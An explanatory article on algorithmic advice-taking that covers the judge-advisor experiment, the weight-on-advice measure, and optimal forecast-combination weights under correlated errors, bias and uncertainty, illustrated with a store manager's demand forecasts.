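# How much weight algorithmic advice deserves

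## Taking advice from an algorithm, and how reliance is measured

Algorithmic advice is an estimate or recommendation that a formula, a statistical model or a computer program produces for a person who makes the final decision. For example, a store manager might read a demand forecast before placing an order, or an admissions officer might see an applicant's predicted grade. Each has a view, or could form one, and must decide how much the algorithm's output should change it. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how people make that decision, and the statistics of combining forecasts offers a standard for how they should make it.

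Even crude algorithms tend to forecast well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traces the question of how much weight to give them to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and concluded that algorithms did better than people. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and behaviour and put the algorithms' average advantage at 10%. These results are a good reason to listen to an algorithm, but they don't settle how far to move towards its advice in a given case, because the less accurate of two forecasters may still have information the other lacks.

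Researchers in this area use "algorithm" broadly. Dietvorst and colleagues apply the word to any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. In several experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the algorithm only averaged other people's guesses.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most laboratory work on numerical advice uses the judge-advisor system, a design that goes back to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley on advice between people. A participant (the "judge") answers a question with a number, sees an advisor's number, and answers again. The first answer is the initial estimate and the second is the final estimate.

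Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. In the sample question, a judge first dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, then saw that "advisor K" had said 1830, and then gave a final best estimate. A computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 estimates that other students had made earlier. The students weren't told the right answers as they went, but they earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

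Researchers adapted the design to study algorithms by changing the source of the advice, or only its label. The design is still in use. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compare advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with a person's judgment.

The design needs the initial estimate to distinguish a judge who followed the advice from one who would have arrived at the same number alone. When people see the algorithm's output before committing to an answer, as they often do at work, researchers need another measure. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, tests whether different algorithmic scores lead to different decisions about the same individual.

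### Weight on advice

Suppose a manager expects to sell 200 units of a product, sees an algorithm's forecast of 240, and settles on 224. The advice lay 40 units away and the manager moved 24 of them. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the person covers:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (224 − 200) / (240 − 200) = 0.6

A weight of 0 means that the manager ignored the algorithm, and a weight of 1 means that the manager adopted its number. The final estimate is also an average of the two numbers using this weight, here 60% of 240 plus 40% of 200.

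The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and unstable when the two nearly coincide, because rounding the final estimate by a single unit can then change the weight substantially. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A manager who responded to the advice of 240 by cutting the forecast from 200 to 190 would have a weight of −0.25. Such cases are rare (in Yaniv's first study, over 95% of final estimates lay between the initial estimate and the advice). Logg and colleagues followed common practice and reset negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which removes the distinction between moving away from the advice and ignoring it.

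A mean weight of 0.3 could come from people who always move three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from people who adopt the advice in three cases out of ten and otherwise keep their own number. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model a judge who first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only a compromise requires a weight between 0 and 1. The mean weight among Yaniv's students was 0.27, but in 22% of individual trials the weight was about 0.7 or more.

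### When there is no halfway point

The manager could settle on 224 because demand is a number. In accept-or-reject decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or operate on a patient, a person can only follow the algorithm's recommendation or reject it.

Experimenters can also impose that restriction on a numerical task. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to forecast how well business-school students had done, as percentiles among their classmates. Before making ten paid forecasts, each participant had to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine the bonus in all ten rounds. A participant who thought the model somewhat better, and would have moved most of the way towards its forecast each time, could not express that.

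For such tasks, researchers count how often people follow the algorithm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the recommendation. The result depends on which cases researchers count. If a loan officer and an algorithm agree from the start on 80 of 100 applications, and the officer switches to the algorithm's recommendation on 5 of the other 20, the final decisions match the algorithm's in 85% of cases, but the officer switched in only 25% of the disagreements. The second figure, the reliance level, is closer to what weight on advice measures, although a reliance level of 0.25 and a weight of 0.25 describe very different behaviour.

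### How forecasts go wrong

Whether 0.6 was a sensible weight depends on the errors of the two sources. Yaniv treats a forecast as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. If a forecaster predicts sales of 215, 205, 215 and 205 units for four products that each sell 200, the forecasts are 10 units too high on average, which is the bias, and they scatter 5 units either side of that average. The squares of the four errors (15, 5, 15 and 5) average 125, which is the squared bias, 100, plus the variance of the scatter, 25. The expected squared error is the same average taken over all the cases that might come up, and the statistical aim of combining forecasts is to make it small.

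Squaring errors makes one miss of 20 units count as much as four misses of 10. Not every business's losses grow that way, and Yaniv reports absolute errors in years. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, prefer squared error because the mathematics is easier, and say that the choice affects the size of the differences between strategies but not their order.

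Now suppose the manager's forecasts have a typical error of 20 units, the algorithm's have a typical error of 10, and neither is biased. For an unbiased source, the expected squared error is the error variance, and the typical error is its square root. The manager's error variance is therefore 400 and the algorithm's is 100, a quarter as large. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the manager's forecast is still the closer one in about 30% of cases.

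What the manager can gain from the algorithm depends also on the error correlation, written ρ, which measures how far the two err in the same direction on the same cases. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that the manager misses by +20, −20, +20 and −20 on four products and takes the midpoint between the two forecasts each time:

| ρ | Algorithm's errors | Errors of the midpoint | Average squared error of the midpoint |
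|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10, −10, +10, −10 | +15, −15, +15, −15 | 225 |
| 0 | +10, −10, −10, +10 | +15, −15, +5, −5 | 125 |
| −1 | −10, +10, −10, +10 | +5, −5, +5, −5 | 25 |

The algorithm is equally accurate in every row, and the midpoint always has a smaller expected squared error than the manager's own estimate (400). The benefit shrinks as the two errors become more correlated, because errors in the same direction cannot cancel. With ρ at 0, the midpoint is worse than the algorithm alone (100), so an even split is not the optimal weight, the one that minimizes expected squared error, for two sources that differ this much in accuracy.

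In the Suez question, the two errors happen to nearly cancel. The canal opened in 1869, so 1905 is 36 years too late and 1830 is 39 years too early, and the midpoint misses by less than two years. The errors of a manager and an algorithm that both learn from the same past sales will seldom cancel so well, since a road closure that neither predicted will push both forecasts the same way. Yaniv's third study is close to the extreme case of shared error. A computer generated the "advice" by adding a constant to the student's own estimate or subtracting one from it, so the advice largely repeated the student's error. The average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4, compared with a fall from 56.2 to 44.8 in the first study, where the advice came from other students.

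### Aversion, appreciation and the need for a benchmark

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm aversion" to mean the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, which they observed especially in people who had seen the algorithm err. Other researchers use the term more loosely, for any case in which people rely on an algorithm less than some benchmark level or less than they would on a human advisor.

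Logg and colleagues use the term "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite tendency, giving advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. They tested for it by showing everyone the same number, such as 163 pounds for the weight of a person in a photograph, and changing only the stated source.

Neither label follows from a measured weight alone, and "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" also mean little without a stated benchmark. The manager's weight of 0.6 is too high if the right standard is an even split, as it would be with an equally skilled and independent colleague, but too low if the right standard is to adopt the algorithm's number. If the same manager gives human advisors a weight of 0.3, then 0.6 is appreciation, however accurate the result. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, the weight on an algorithm's advice was 0.34, which was higher than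 the 0.24 on another person's advice but far below the 1.0 that the researchers considered correct.

How much people rely on advice is a separate question from how much they should. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, distinguish them by analysing the same data twice, once to find the rules people follow when they revise their estimates and once to find the rules that would make those estimates more accurate. A third question, how much accuracy people lose through the difference, gets less attention.

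In Yaniv's first study, students gave advice an average weight of 0.27. Their advisors were fellow students who were about as accurate, so an even split of 0.5 is a natural benchmark. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the weight that would have worked best on each trial, and these weights averaged 0.44. Nobody could have known them at the time, which is why Bednarik and Schultze insist on weights that can be stated in advance. By either standard, the students relied too little on advice. Even so, the advice cut their error by about a fifth. Giving it 0.17 more weight in every trial would have reduced their error by only another 3 to 6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 30 people.

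Giving advice too little weight can increase error much more than this when the advisor is accurate. When two unbiased sources err independently, the expected squared error of a blend is the sum of each source's error variance multiplied by the square of its weight. At a weight of 0.27 on the algorithm, the manager's expected squared error is about 220, which is a typical error of 14.8 units. At 0.5 it is 125, and the typical error is 11.2 units, a quarter less. If the advisor were instead a colleague as inaccurate as the manager, the same change in weight would reduce the typical error by only 9%, from 15.6 to 14.1 units.

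Accuracy also depends on how much the weight given to the algorithm varies from case to case. A manager who always moves three tenths of the way towards the algorithm's number has an expected squared error of 205. One who adopts the number in a random three cases out of ten and ignores it in the rest has the same average weight, but an expected squared error of 310.

When people must either accept or reject an algorithm's advice, they can't compromise between it and their own judgment, so any loss must have another source. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes the loss caused by following the algorithm too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell different cases apart. A loan officer who overrules the algorithm exactly as often as a perfectly rational one would, but on the wrong applications, suffers only the second kind of loss.

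## The best weight when accuracy and shared errors are known

Suppose the manager knows exactly how accurate both forecasts are and how strongly their errors are correlated. Nobody knows this much in practice, but the best weight then takes only a few lines of algebra to find, and solving this case makes the harder ones easier to understand. The manager's typical error is still 20 units and the algorithm's is 10, and neither forecast is biased.

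### Independent errors

Write w for the weight on the algorithm, σh for the typical error of the human and σa for that of the algorithm. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

V(w) = w²σa² + (1 − w)²σh² = 100w² + 400(1 − w)²

Raising w adds to the first term and takes away from the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where 200w = 800(1 − w), or w = 0.8. With symbols in place of numbers, the optimal weight, w*, is

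w* = σh² / (σh² + σa²)

A manager who expected to sell 200 units and then sees a forecast of 240 should therefore settle on 232. Across many products, estimates weighted this way have an error variance of 80, compared with 100 for the algorithm alone and 125 for an even split. Ignoring the manager's estimate would raise the expected squared error by a quarter, even though the manager is a much less accurate forecaster than the algorithm.

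The error variance of 80 can be derived from precision, which is the reciprocal of error variance. When independent sources are weighted optimally, their precisions add up: 1/400 + 1/100 = 1/80. The algorithm is as precise as the average estimate of four such managers with independent errors, and the manager and the algorithm together are as precise as the average of five.

Bednarik and Schultze derive the same weight differently. They assume that both errors follow a normal distribution and find the true value that would make the two estimates most likely. That value is the weighted average above, so the formula doesn't depend on deciding beforehand to average the estimates. They conclude that neither estimate should be ignored as long as both error variances are finite and above zero.

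They also consider the case where the only choices are to split the difference or pick one of the two numbers. Splitting is better until one error variance is three times the other, which means a typical error about 1.7 times as large. In the example the ratio is 4, so a manager limited to these two choices should adopt the algorithm's number. If the algorithm's typical error were 12 instead of 10, the even split would be slightly better, with an error variance of 136 against 144 for the algorithm alone.

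Some models of people working with algorithms leave out this gain from cancelling errors. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, assume that, within any one type of case, the combined system's loss lies between the person's loss and the algorithm's. A team can then outperform both of its members only by relying more on each one in the types of case where it is stronger. They justify the assumption by describing a person who interpolates between the two predictions. That justification fails for numerical forecasts judged by squared error, because a number between two forecasts can be closer to the truth than either. The manager's blend has an error variance of 80, below both 100 and 400, even though it uses the same weight on every product.

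### Shared errors

If the manager and the algorithm learned from the same past sales, their errors are probably correlated, and the expected squared error has a third term:

V(w) = w²σa² + (1 − w)²σh² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

w* = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

which reduces to the earlier formula when ρ is 0. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit the result to Bates and Granger, whose 1969 paper made the combination of forecasts a subject of its own. The correlation in the formula is between errors. The forecasts themselves will be highly correlated even when ρ is 0, since both will be high for products that sell well, and this says nothing about the right weight.

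In the example, ρσhσa is 200ρ, and the results are these:

| ρ | Optimal weight on the algorithm | Error variance at that weight | Error variance of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 80 | 125 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 93.75 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 100 | 175 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 92.7 | 195 |

Adopting the algorithm's number gives 100 in every row, since the manager's errors then don't affect the result. Including the manager's estimate still improves on that at a correlation of 0.25, but by much less than at 0, and it gives no improvement at 0.5.

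The reason is clearer if the final estimate is treated as the algorithm's number plus a correction towards the manager's. The correction helps only if the gap between the two numbers predicts the algorithm's error, as it does when their errors are independent. In that case, when the algorithm's forecast is 40 units above the manager's, it is too high by 8 units on average, so the best estimate is 8 units below it. As ρ rises, a low estimate from the manager is weaker evidence that the algorithm is too high, because the two tend to be too low together. At ρ = 0.5 these tendencies cancel exactly, and the gap no longer predicts the algorithm's error.

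The manager's forecast can reach this point by being a noisy copy of the algorithm's. Radchenko and colleagues describe the general case, in which one forecast equals the other plus unrelated noise. Suppose the manager takes the algorithm's forecast and adds a hunch unrelated to demand, typically about 17 units in size (a variance of 300). The manager's error variance is then 100 + 300 = 400, the correlation with the algorithm's error is exactly 0.5, and it is best to remove the hunch and use the algorithm's forecast alone. A manager who looks at the algorithm's output before forming a view may be closer to this case than to independence.

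### When full adoption is right

The weight left for the person is 1 − w*, and its sign depends on σa² − ρσhσa. It is positive when ρ is below σa/σh and zero when ρ equals σa/σh. So full adoption is optimal when the correlation equals the ratio of the algorithm's typical error to the person's. Above that point the formula asks for a weight greater than 1, and full adoption is the best that anyone can do who stays between the two numbers. For a person who won't go beyond the algorithm's forecast, then, the condition for adopting it outright is

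ρ ≥ σa/σh

The more accurate the algorithm, the less shared error it takes to meet this condition. The next table keeps the manager's typical error at 20 and varies the algorithm's.

| Algorithm's typical error | Optimal weight if errors are independent | Typical error of that blend | Correlation at which the manager's estimate deserves no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.55 | 13.4 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.64 | 12.0 | 0.75 |
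| 10 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 4.9 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

An algorithm's estimate should rarely be adopted outright if it is only slightly better than the manager's, unless the two make nearly the same mistakes. In the top row, adding an independent manager's estimate reduces the typical error from 18 units to 13.4, a large improvement to give up for the convenience of using the algorithm's number alone. In the bottom row, a correlation of 0.1 makes the manager's estimate redundant, and even at zero correlation it reduces the error by only about a hundredth of a unit. With an algorithm that accurate, it doesn't matter much whether full adoption is strictly optimal.

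In practice, error correlations vary with the forecasters. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) compared four econometric models that forecast the growth of American national product, using quarterly data from 1971 to 1982. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. At a correlation of 0.9, full adoption of the more accurate source is right once its typical error is 10% smaller than the other's. But professional economists built all four models, and the models forecast the same economy. A store manager who talks to customers may share far fewer errors with a sales algorithm, because information that the person has and the algorithm does not use is one of the main things that keeps ρ low.

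### Better advice can deserve less weight

When an algorithm is more accurate than a manager, the manager should give its forecast more weight after learning that both forecasts draw on the same sales records. The manager might instead move less towards it, thinking that it adds little new information. As the error correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the optimal weight on the algorithm rises from 0.8 to 1. The advice still becomes less valuable, because it reduces the manager's error variance from 400 to 100 rather than to 80.

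The manager is right that shared information makes the algorithm's advice worth less, but it reduces the value of the manager's own estimate even more. The algorithm's forecast now includes nearly everything useful in that estimate and avoids errors that the manager makes. Since the two weights must add up to a fixed total, the algorithm's weight rises.

Correlation between errors always moves weight towards the more accurate source, so it lowers the weight that a less accurate advisor's advice deserves. Suppose a trainee with a typical error of 40 units advises the manager. If their errors are independent, the trainee's advice deserves a weight of 0.2 and lowers the manager's error variance from 400 to 320. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the advice deserves no weight.

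If the sources are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half at any correlation below 1, but averaging helps less as the correlation rises. When the manager and a colleague each have a typical error of 20 units, either estimate alone has an error variance of 400. The error variance of the midpoint is 200 if their errors are independent, 300 if the correlation is 0.5 and 380 if it is 0.9. In the last case the colleague's opinion still deserves as much weight as the manager's own, but using it reduces the error variance by only 5%.

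### What a wrong weight costs

Let D stand for the variance of the difference between the two estimates, which is the denominator of the optimal weight:

D = σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa

The expected squared error at any weight w is then

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² × D

A person who uses w instead of w* gets an estimate that differs from the best blend by (w − w*) times the gap between the two estimates. The best blend's error is uncorrelated with the gap, because otherwise changing the weight would reduce that error. On average, the squared difference therefore adds to the best blend's squared error.

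With independent errors D is 500, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is 300. Here is the manager's error variance at several weights:

| Weight on the algorithm | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.27 | 220 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 175 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 148 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 127 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 112 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 103 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Small departures from the best weight add little error. If errors are independent, a manager who uses 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8 has a typical error of 9.2 units instead of 8.9, a difference that would be hard to notice in a year of sales. The increase in mean squared error is proportional to the square of the departure, so a weight that is 0.4 off adds sixteen times as much as one that is 0.1 off.

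If the errors are independent, the weight of 0.6 that took the manager from 200 to 224 is exactly as good as adopting the algorithm's number (a weight of 1), since both are 0.2 from the optimum of 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weight of 0.6 is clearly worse (148 against 100). Whether it reflects a harmful reluctance to use the algorithm therefore depends on ρ, which can't be determined by comparing the two parties' accuracy.

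The formula also explains why the students in Yaniv's first study lost so little accuracy by discounting advice. If we simplify by treating the average of the best weights as the best weight for every trial, the students gave advice 0.17 too little weight. This increased their average squared error by only 3% of the average squared gap between the student's estimate and the advice.

Varying the weight at random from case to case increases the expected error, because the average of (w − w*)² equals the squared distance of the mean weight from the optimum plus the variance of the weights. For example, adopting the algorithm's number in a random three cases out of ten gives the same mean weight as always moving three tenths of the way toward it, but the weights have a variance of 0.21, which adds 0.21 × 500 = 105 to the expected squared error. Varying the weight can reduce error only when the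 variation tracks real differences between cases.

The manager can estimate D without knowing the actual outcomes, unlike most quantities in these formulas, by recording both forecasts for a few dozen products and averaging the squared gaps between them. If the gaps are small compared with the errors that matter to the business, the exact weight matters little.

### Weights above 1

At a correlation of 0.7, the optimal weight in the example is 1.18. A manager who started at 200 and saw the algorithm forecast 240 would move to about 247, which is higher than both forecasts. This makes sense because the two usually err in the same direction and the manager usually errs by more. If the manager's figure is the lower one, both are most likely too low, and the manager can use the gap between them to estimate how much to add. If the correlation is perfect, and the manager misses by 20 units whenever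 the algorithm misses by 10 in the same direction, a weight of 2 removes the error completely.

However, the calculation is sensitive to errors in its inputs. If the correlation really is 0.7, a weight of 1.18 lowers the error variance from the algorithm's 100 to 92.7. If the manager has overestimated the correlation and it is really 0.5, the same weight raises the variance to 109.9, which is worse than using the algorithm alone.

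The weight is even less stable when the two sources are almost equally accurate. Suppose a manager has a typical error of 11 units and an algorithm has a typical error of 10. The optimal weight on the algorithm is 0.96 at a correlation of 0.90, 1.38 at 0.95 and 2.44 at 0.98. If the manager's typical error is instead 10 and the algorithm's is 11, the optimal weight at a correlation of 0.95 is −0.38. No realistic record of past forecasts could reliably distinguish these cases. The potential gain is also small. In the original example, at a correlation of 0.95, the optimal weight reduces the error variance from 100 for the algorithm alone to 98.3, while mistakenly using the weight for 0.98 raises it to 112.

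Clemen and Winkler calculated optimal weights for the four econometric models from the models' recent errors and used them to combine the next forecasts. In one case, where they had used only five past quarters, the weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the combined forecast was a contraction of 9%. Actual growth was 6.8%. In their main tests, which used twenty past quarters, forcing the combined forecast to stay within the range of the individual forecasts reduced the mean squared error by an average of 6.9%. Ignoring the correlations between the models' errors reduced it by 17.4%, and a simple average did about as well.

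That last result doesn't show that correlations are unimportant, because the four models were about equally accurate, which made equal weights nearly right whatever the correlations were. Clemen and Winkler left open whether simple averages would do as well among forecasters of very different ability. In the manager's case they would not, since an even split at a correlation of 0.5 has an error variance of 175, against 100 for adopting the algorithm's forecast.

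Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, extended the method from single numbers to whole probability distributions and found the combined distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, identify unstable estimated weights as an important reason why weighting schemes that allow for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) point out that the formula is optimal only for someone who knows the variances and covariances.

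Many forecasters reset any weight outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. That seems sensible for one person with one algorithm, and it loses little accuracy in the cases above. It is more questionable as a general rule. Radchenko and colleagues found that such trimming helps because it stabilizes the weights, but that the cut-off at zero is arbitrary. When they combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, allowing somewhat negative weights often did better than forbidding them, in some cases by more than 10%.

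### How many independent opinions?

A manager may have several algorithms to consult, or an algorithm that is itself an average of several others. The formula for two sources extends to any number, and when all of them are equally accurate and equally correlated, the best combination is the plain average. For k sources, each with error variance σ² and with correlation ρ between every pair, the average has an error variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. An average of n independent sources has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the group is worth:

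n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, study this loss for sources whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution, and describe the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reviews cases in which the equivalent number of independent experts can be calculated exactly and others in which it can only be bounded. He argues for training experts in ways that keep their opinions relatively independent.

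Suppose the manager can buy more algorithms, each with a typical error of 10 units. They all learn from the same sales records, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging ten of them lowers the error variance from 100 to 82, and averaging an unlimited number would lower it to 80. Combining just one algorithm with the manager's own estimate, using the best weights, also gives 80 if their errors are independent, even though the manager's error variance is four times the algorithm's.

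The same arithmetic shows how well people can do without the algorithm. The average of four managers' forecasts would match it if their errors were independent, since 400/4 = 100. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, no number of managers would be enough, because the error variance of their average could never fall below 200. Agreement among such managers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) treats dependence as a consequence of information that the experts share. For example, ten managers who have all read the same sales report are largely repeating it.

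### Bias

So far neither source has been biased. Suppose instead that the algorithm's forecasts are 10 units too high on average, perhaps because it was trained on data from years when demand was stronger, and that the variance of its errors is still 100. Its expected squared error is now 200.

If the manager knows about the bias, subtracting 10 from every forecast and then applying the original weight of 0.8 brings the expected squared error back to 80. If the manager has to use the forecast as it stands, the best weight falls to 400/(400 + 200) = 0.67 and the expected squared error is 133. So it is better to correct a known bias than to give the forecast less weight.

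Radchenko and colleagues give the general formula for forecasts with predictable errors. It replaces each error variance with the variance plus the squared bias, and adds the product of the two biases to the shared-error term. If both the manager and the algorithm forecast 10 units too high, the optimal weight goes back to 0.8, as if neither were biased. The expected squared error, however, is 180, because every blend is also biased 10 units too high. Biases in opposite directions partly cancel, which makes blending more attractive. If the manager forecasts 10 units too low and the algorithm 10 units too high, and the manager corrects neither, the best weight is 0.67 and the expected squared error is 100.

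All this assumes that the bias is known. Clemen and Winkler tried adjusting each econometric model's forecasts for its average error, and the combined forecasts became slightly worse. None of the average errors was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the adjustments may well have corrected for noise. A few forecasts that were too high are a weak reason to lower the next one.

### Other measures of error

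If the errors are unbiased and jointly normal, using squared error to measure accuracy doesn't change the best weight. Every blend then has a normal error centred on zero, so the blend with the smallest variance is also the most likely to fall within any given distance of the truth. It also has the smallest average absolute error, which is 7.1 units at the weight of 0.8, compared with 8.0 for the algorithm alone.

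The best weight also stays the same if running out of stock costs more than having stock left over. Suppose each missed sale costs nine times as much as each unsold unit. The manager should then order enough to cover demand with a probability of 90%, which means ordering about 1.28 typical errors above the forecast. That is 11.5 extra units with the best blend and 12.8 with the algorithm alone. These extra units account for the higher cost of running out. The forecast should still use a weight of 0.8, because a smaller error variance lowers the expected cost of both kinds of mistake.

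Bednarik and Schultze's claim that the measure of error doesn't affect the order of strategies holds under their assumption of normal, unbiased errors, but not in general. Suppose an algorithm is exactly right for 99 products out of 100 and misses by 100 units, up or down, on the remaining one, perhaps because someone entered a price wrongly. Its error variance is 100, as before, so by squared error the best fixed weight is still 0.8. By average absolute error, full adoption is far better. It misses by 1 unit on average, while the blend misses by about 4 because it moves 99 correct forecasts towards the manager's number to reduce one large error. A manager who could recognize the absurd forecast would do better still by rejecting it and adopting all the others.

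## The best weight when accuracy is uncertain

A manager who doesn't know the error variances or the correlation still has to choose a weight. The manager still aims to minimize expected squared error, but now averages over the possible values of those quantities as well as over the possible cases. The manager may be unsure whether the algorithm is biased, how large its errors are, and how far it shares the manager's own mistakes. These doubts have different effects, and some raise the algorithm's weight.

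### A bias that may or may not exist

Suppose developers trained the algorithm on sales in one region and the manager works in another. Its forecasts may run too high or too low in the manager's region, and the manager can't tell which. The possible bias has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 units. Because the mean is zero, the manager has nothing to subtract, and the variance of the possible bias adds to the algorithm's error variance. With independent errors, the best weight on the algorithm's forecast falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and the expected squared error rises from 80 to 133, the same as if the manager left a known bias of 10 units uncorrected.

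A bias affects every forecast in the same way, so the manager can gradually estimate it from past outcomes. If the possible bias and the scatter are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the remaining variance in the estimate of the bias after n outcomes is 100/(n + 1). After four outcomes, this variance is 20 and the best weight is back up to 0.77. The manager should also start correcting the forecasts, but by less than the average error so far. If the first four forecasts were 10 units too high on average, the best correction is 8 units, because part of that average is probably noise.

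Some doubts affect both forecasts equally. For example, a new competitor might shift demand by an amount that neither forecast reflects. This adds the same amount to the variance of each forecast's error and to the covariance of the two errors. These additions cancel in the formula for the optimal weight, which stays at 0.8. A manager who thinks the market may be about to change, but doesn't know in which direction, has a reason to hold more spare stock but not to give the algorithm less weight.

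### A small chance of large errors

For any fixed weight, the expected squared error depends on the expected variance of each source. Suppose the algorithm's typical error has a 90% chance of being 10 units, as its supplier claims, and a 10% chance of being 40. Its expected variance is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,600 = 250, and the best weight on its advice is 0.62.

Two shortcuts give weights that are too high. Using the average of the two typical errors, 13 units, gives a weight of 0.70. Averaging the weights that would suit each possibility, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.74. The second shortcut fails because the same mistake in the weight adds four times as much expected squared error if the algorithm is bad, when the average squared gap between the two forecasts is 2,000 instead of 500. Milder doubt about the algorithm's accuracy lowers the best weight much less. If the typical error is equally likely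 to be 5 or 15 units, the expected variance is 125 and the best weight is 0.76.

The weight of 0.62 is also right for an algorithm that is sound on nine products in ten and has a typical error of 40 on the tenth. But the manager can learn much more quickly about an algorithm that is good or bad on every product. If its errors are normally distributed, three misses of 10 units each reduce the chance that it is bad from 10% to under 1%, and the weight should rise to 0.78. If the algorithm fails only on particular products, the manager learns little about the next forecast from three good ones, and must either learn to recognize those products or keep the weight at 0.62.

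### Shared errors of unknown size

For a fixed weight, the expected squared error is also linear in the correlation, so only the average of the possible correlations matters. A manager who thinks that 0 and 0.5 are equally likely should act as if the correlation were 0.25 and use a weight of 0.875. Whichever value is true, the resulting error variance is within 5% of the lowest possible.

Uncertainty about the correlation matters more near the condition for full adoption, which in the example is a correlation of 0.5, because the optimal weight there changes almost three times as fast with the correlation as it does near zero. Short records also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the manager measures a correlation of 0.3 over 20 products, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. Over that range the optimal weight on the advice rises from 0.77 to more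 than 1, so the manager can't tell whether their own estimate deserves any weight.

A weight of 0.8 gives an error variance of 80 + 64ρ, which is lower than the 100 from full adoption only if ρ, the correlation between the errors, is below about 0.31. A weight of 0.9 is less risky. It gives a variance of 85 + 36ρ, which is 15 lower than full adoption if the errors are independent and 3 higher if the correlation is 0.5.

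### Doubt about oneself

The manager's own error variance of 400 is also an estimate, and doubt about it raises the algorithm's weight. If only the manager might be biased, and that possible bias has a standard deviation of 10 units, the algorithm's weight rises from 0.80 to 500/600 = 0.83. If both might be biased by that much, independently, the weight is 0.71. If the standard deviation is 20 for the manager's possible bias and still 10 for the algorithm's, doubt doubles the expected variance of both, and the weight is 0.80 again.

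People seem to doubt advice more when they have an estimate of their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), Soll and Mannes gave participants identical feedback on the accuracy of past judgments. Participants averaged other people's estimates when combining them, but often ignored advice when revising their own.

### Misjudging who is better

A person can also be confident and wrong. Bednarik and Schultze model this by taking the true ratio of the advisor's error variance to the judge's, m, and multiplying it by a factor p. A p of 1 means that the judge sees the ratio correctly, and a p above 1 means that the judge overrates their own relative ability. The judge then uses the optimal-weight formula with the wrong ratio:

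weight on advice = 1 / (1 + pm)

In the example, m is 100/400 = 0.25. A manager with a p of 3 acts as if m were 0.75, which amounts to believing their own typical error is 11.5 units when it is 20. They give the algorithm a weight of 1/1.75 = 0.57, which results in an error variance of about 106. That is better than averaging the two forecasts (125) and slightly worse than adopting the algorithm's number (100).

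The next table compares this strategy with two others that Bednarik and Schultze consider. One is to choose whichever source seems better. The other is to average the two sources unless one's error variance seems at least three times the other's, and in that case to choose the one that seems better.

| p | Weight on the algorithm | Error variance: weighting | Error variance: choosing | Error variance: averaging or choosing |
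|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.92 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 89 | 100 | 125 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 106 | 100 | 125 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 143 | 400 | 125 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 254 | 400 | 400 |

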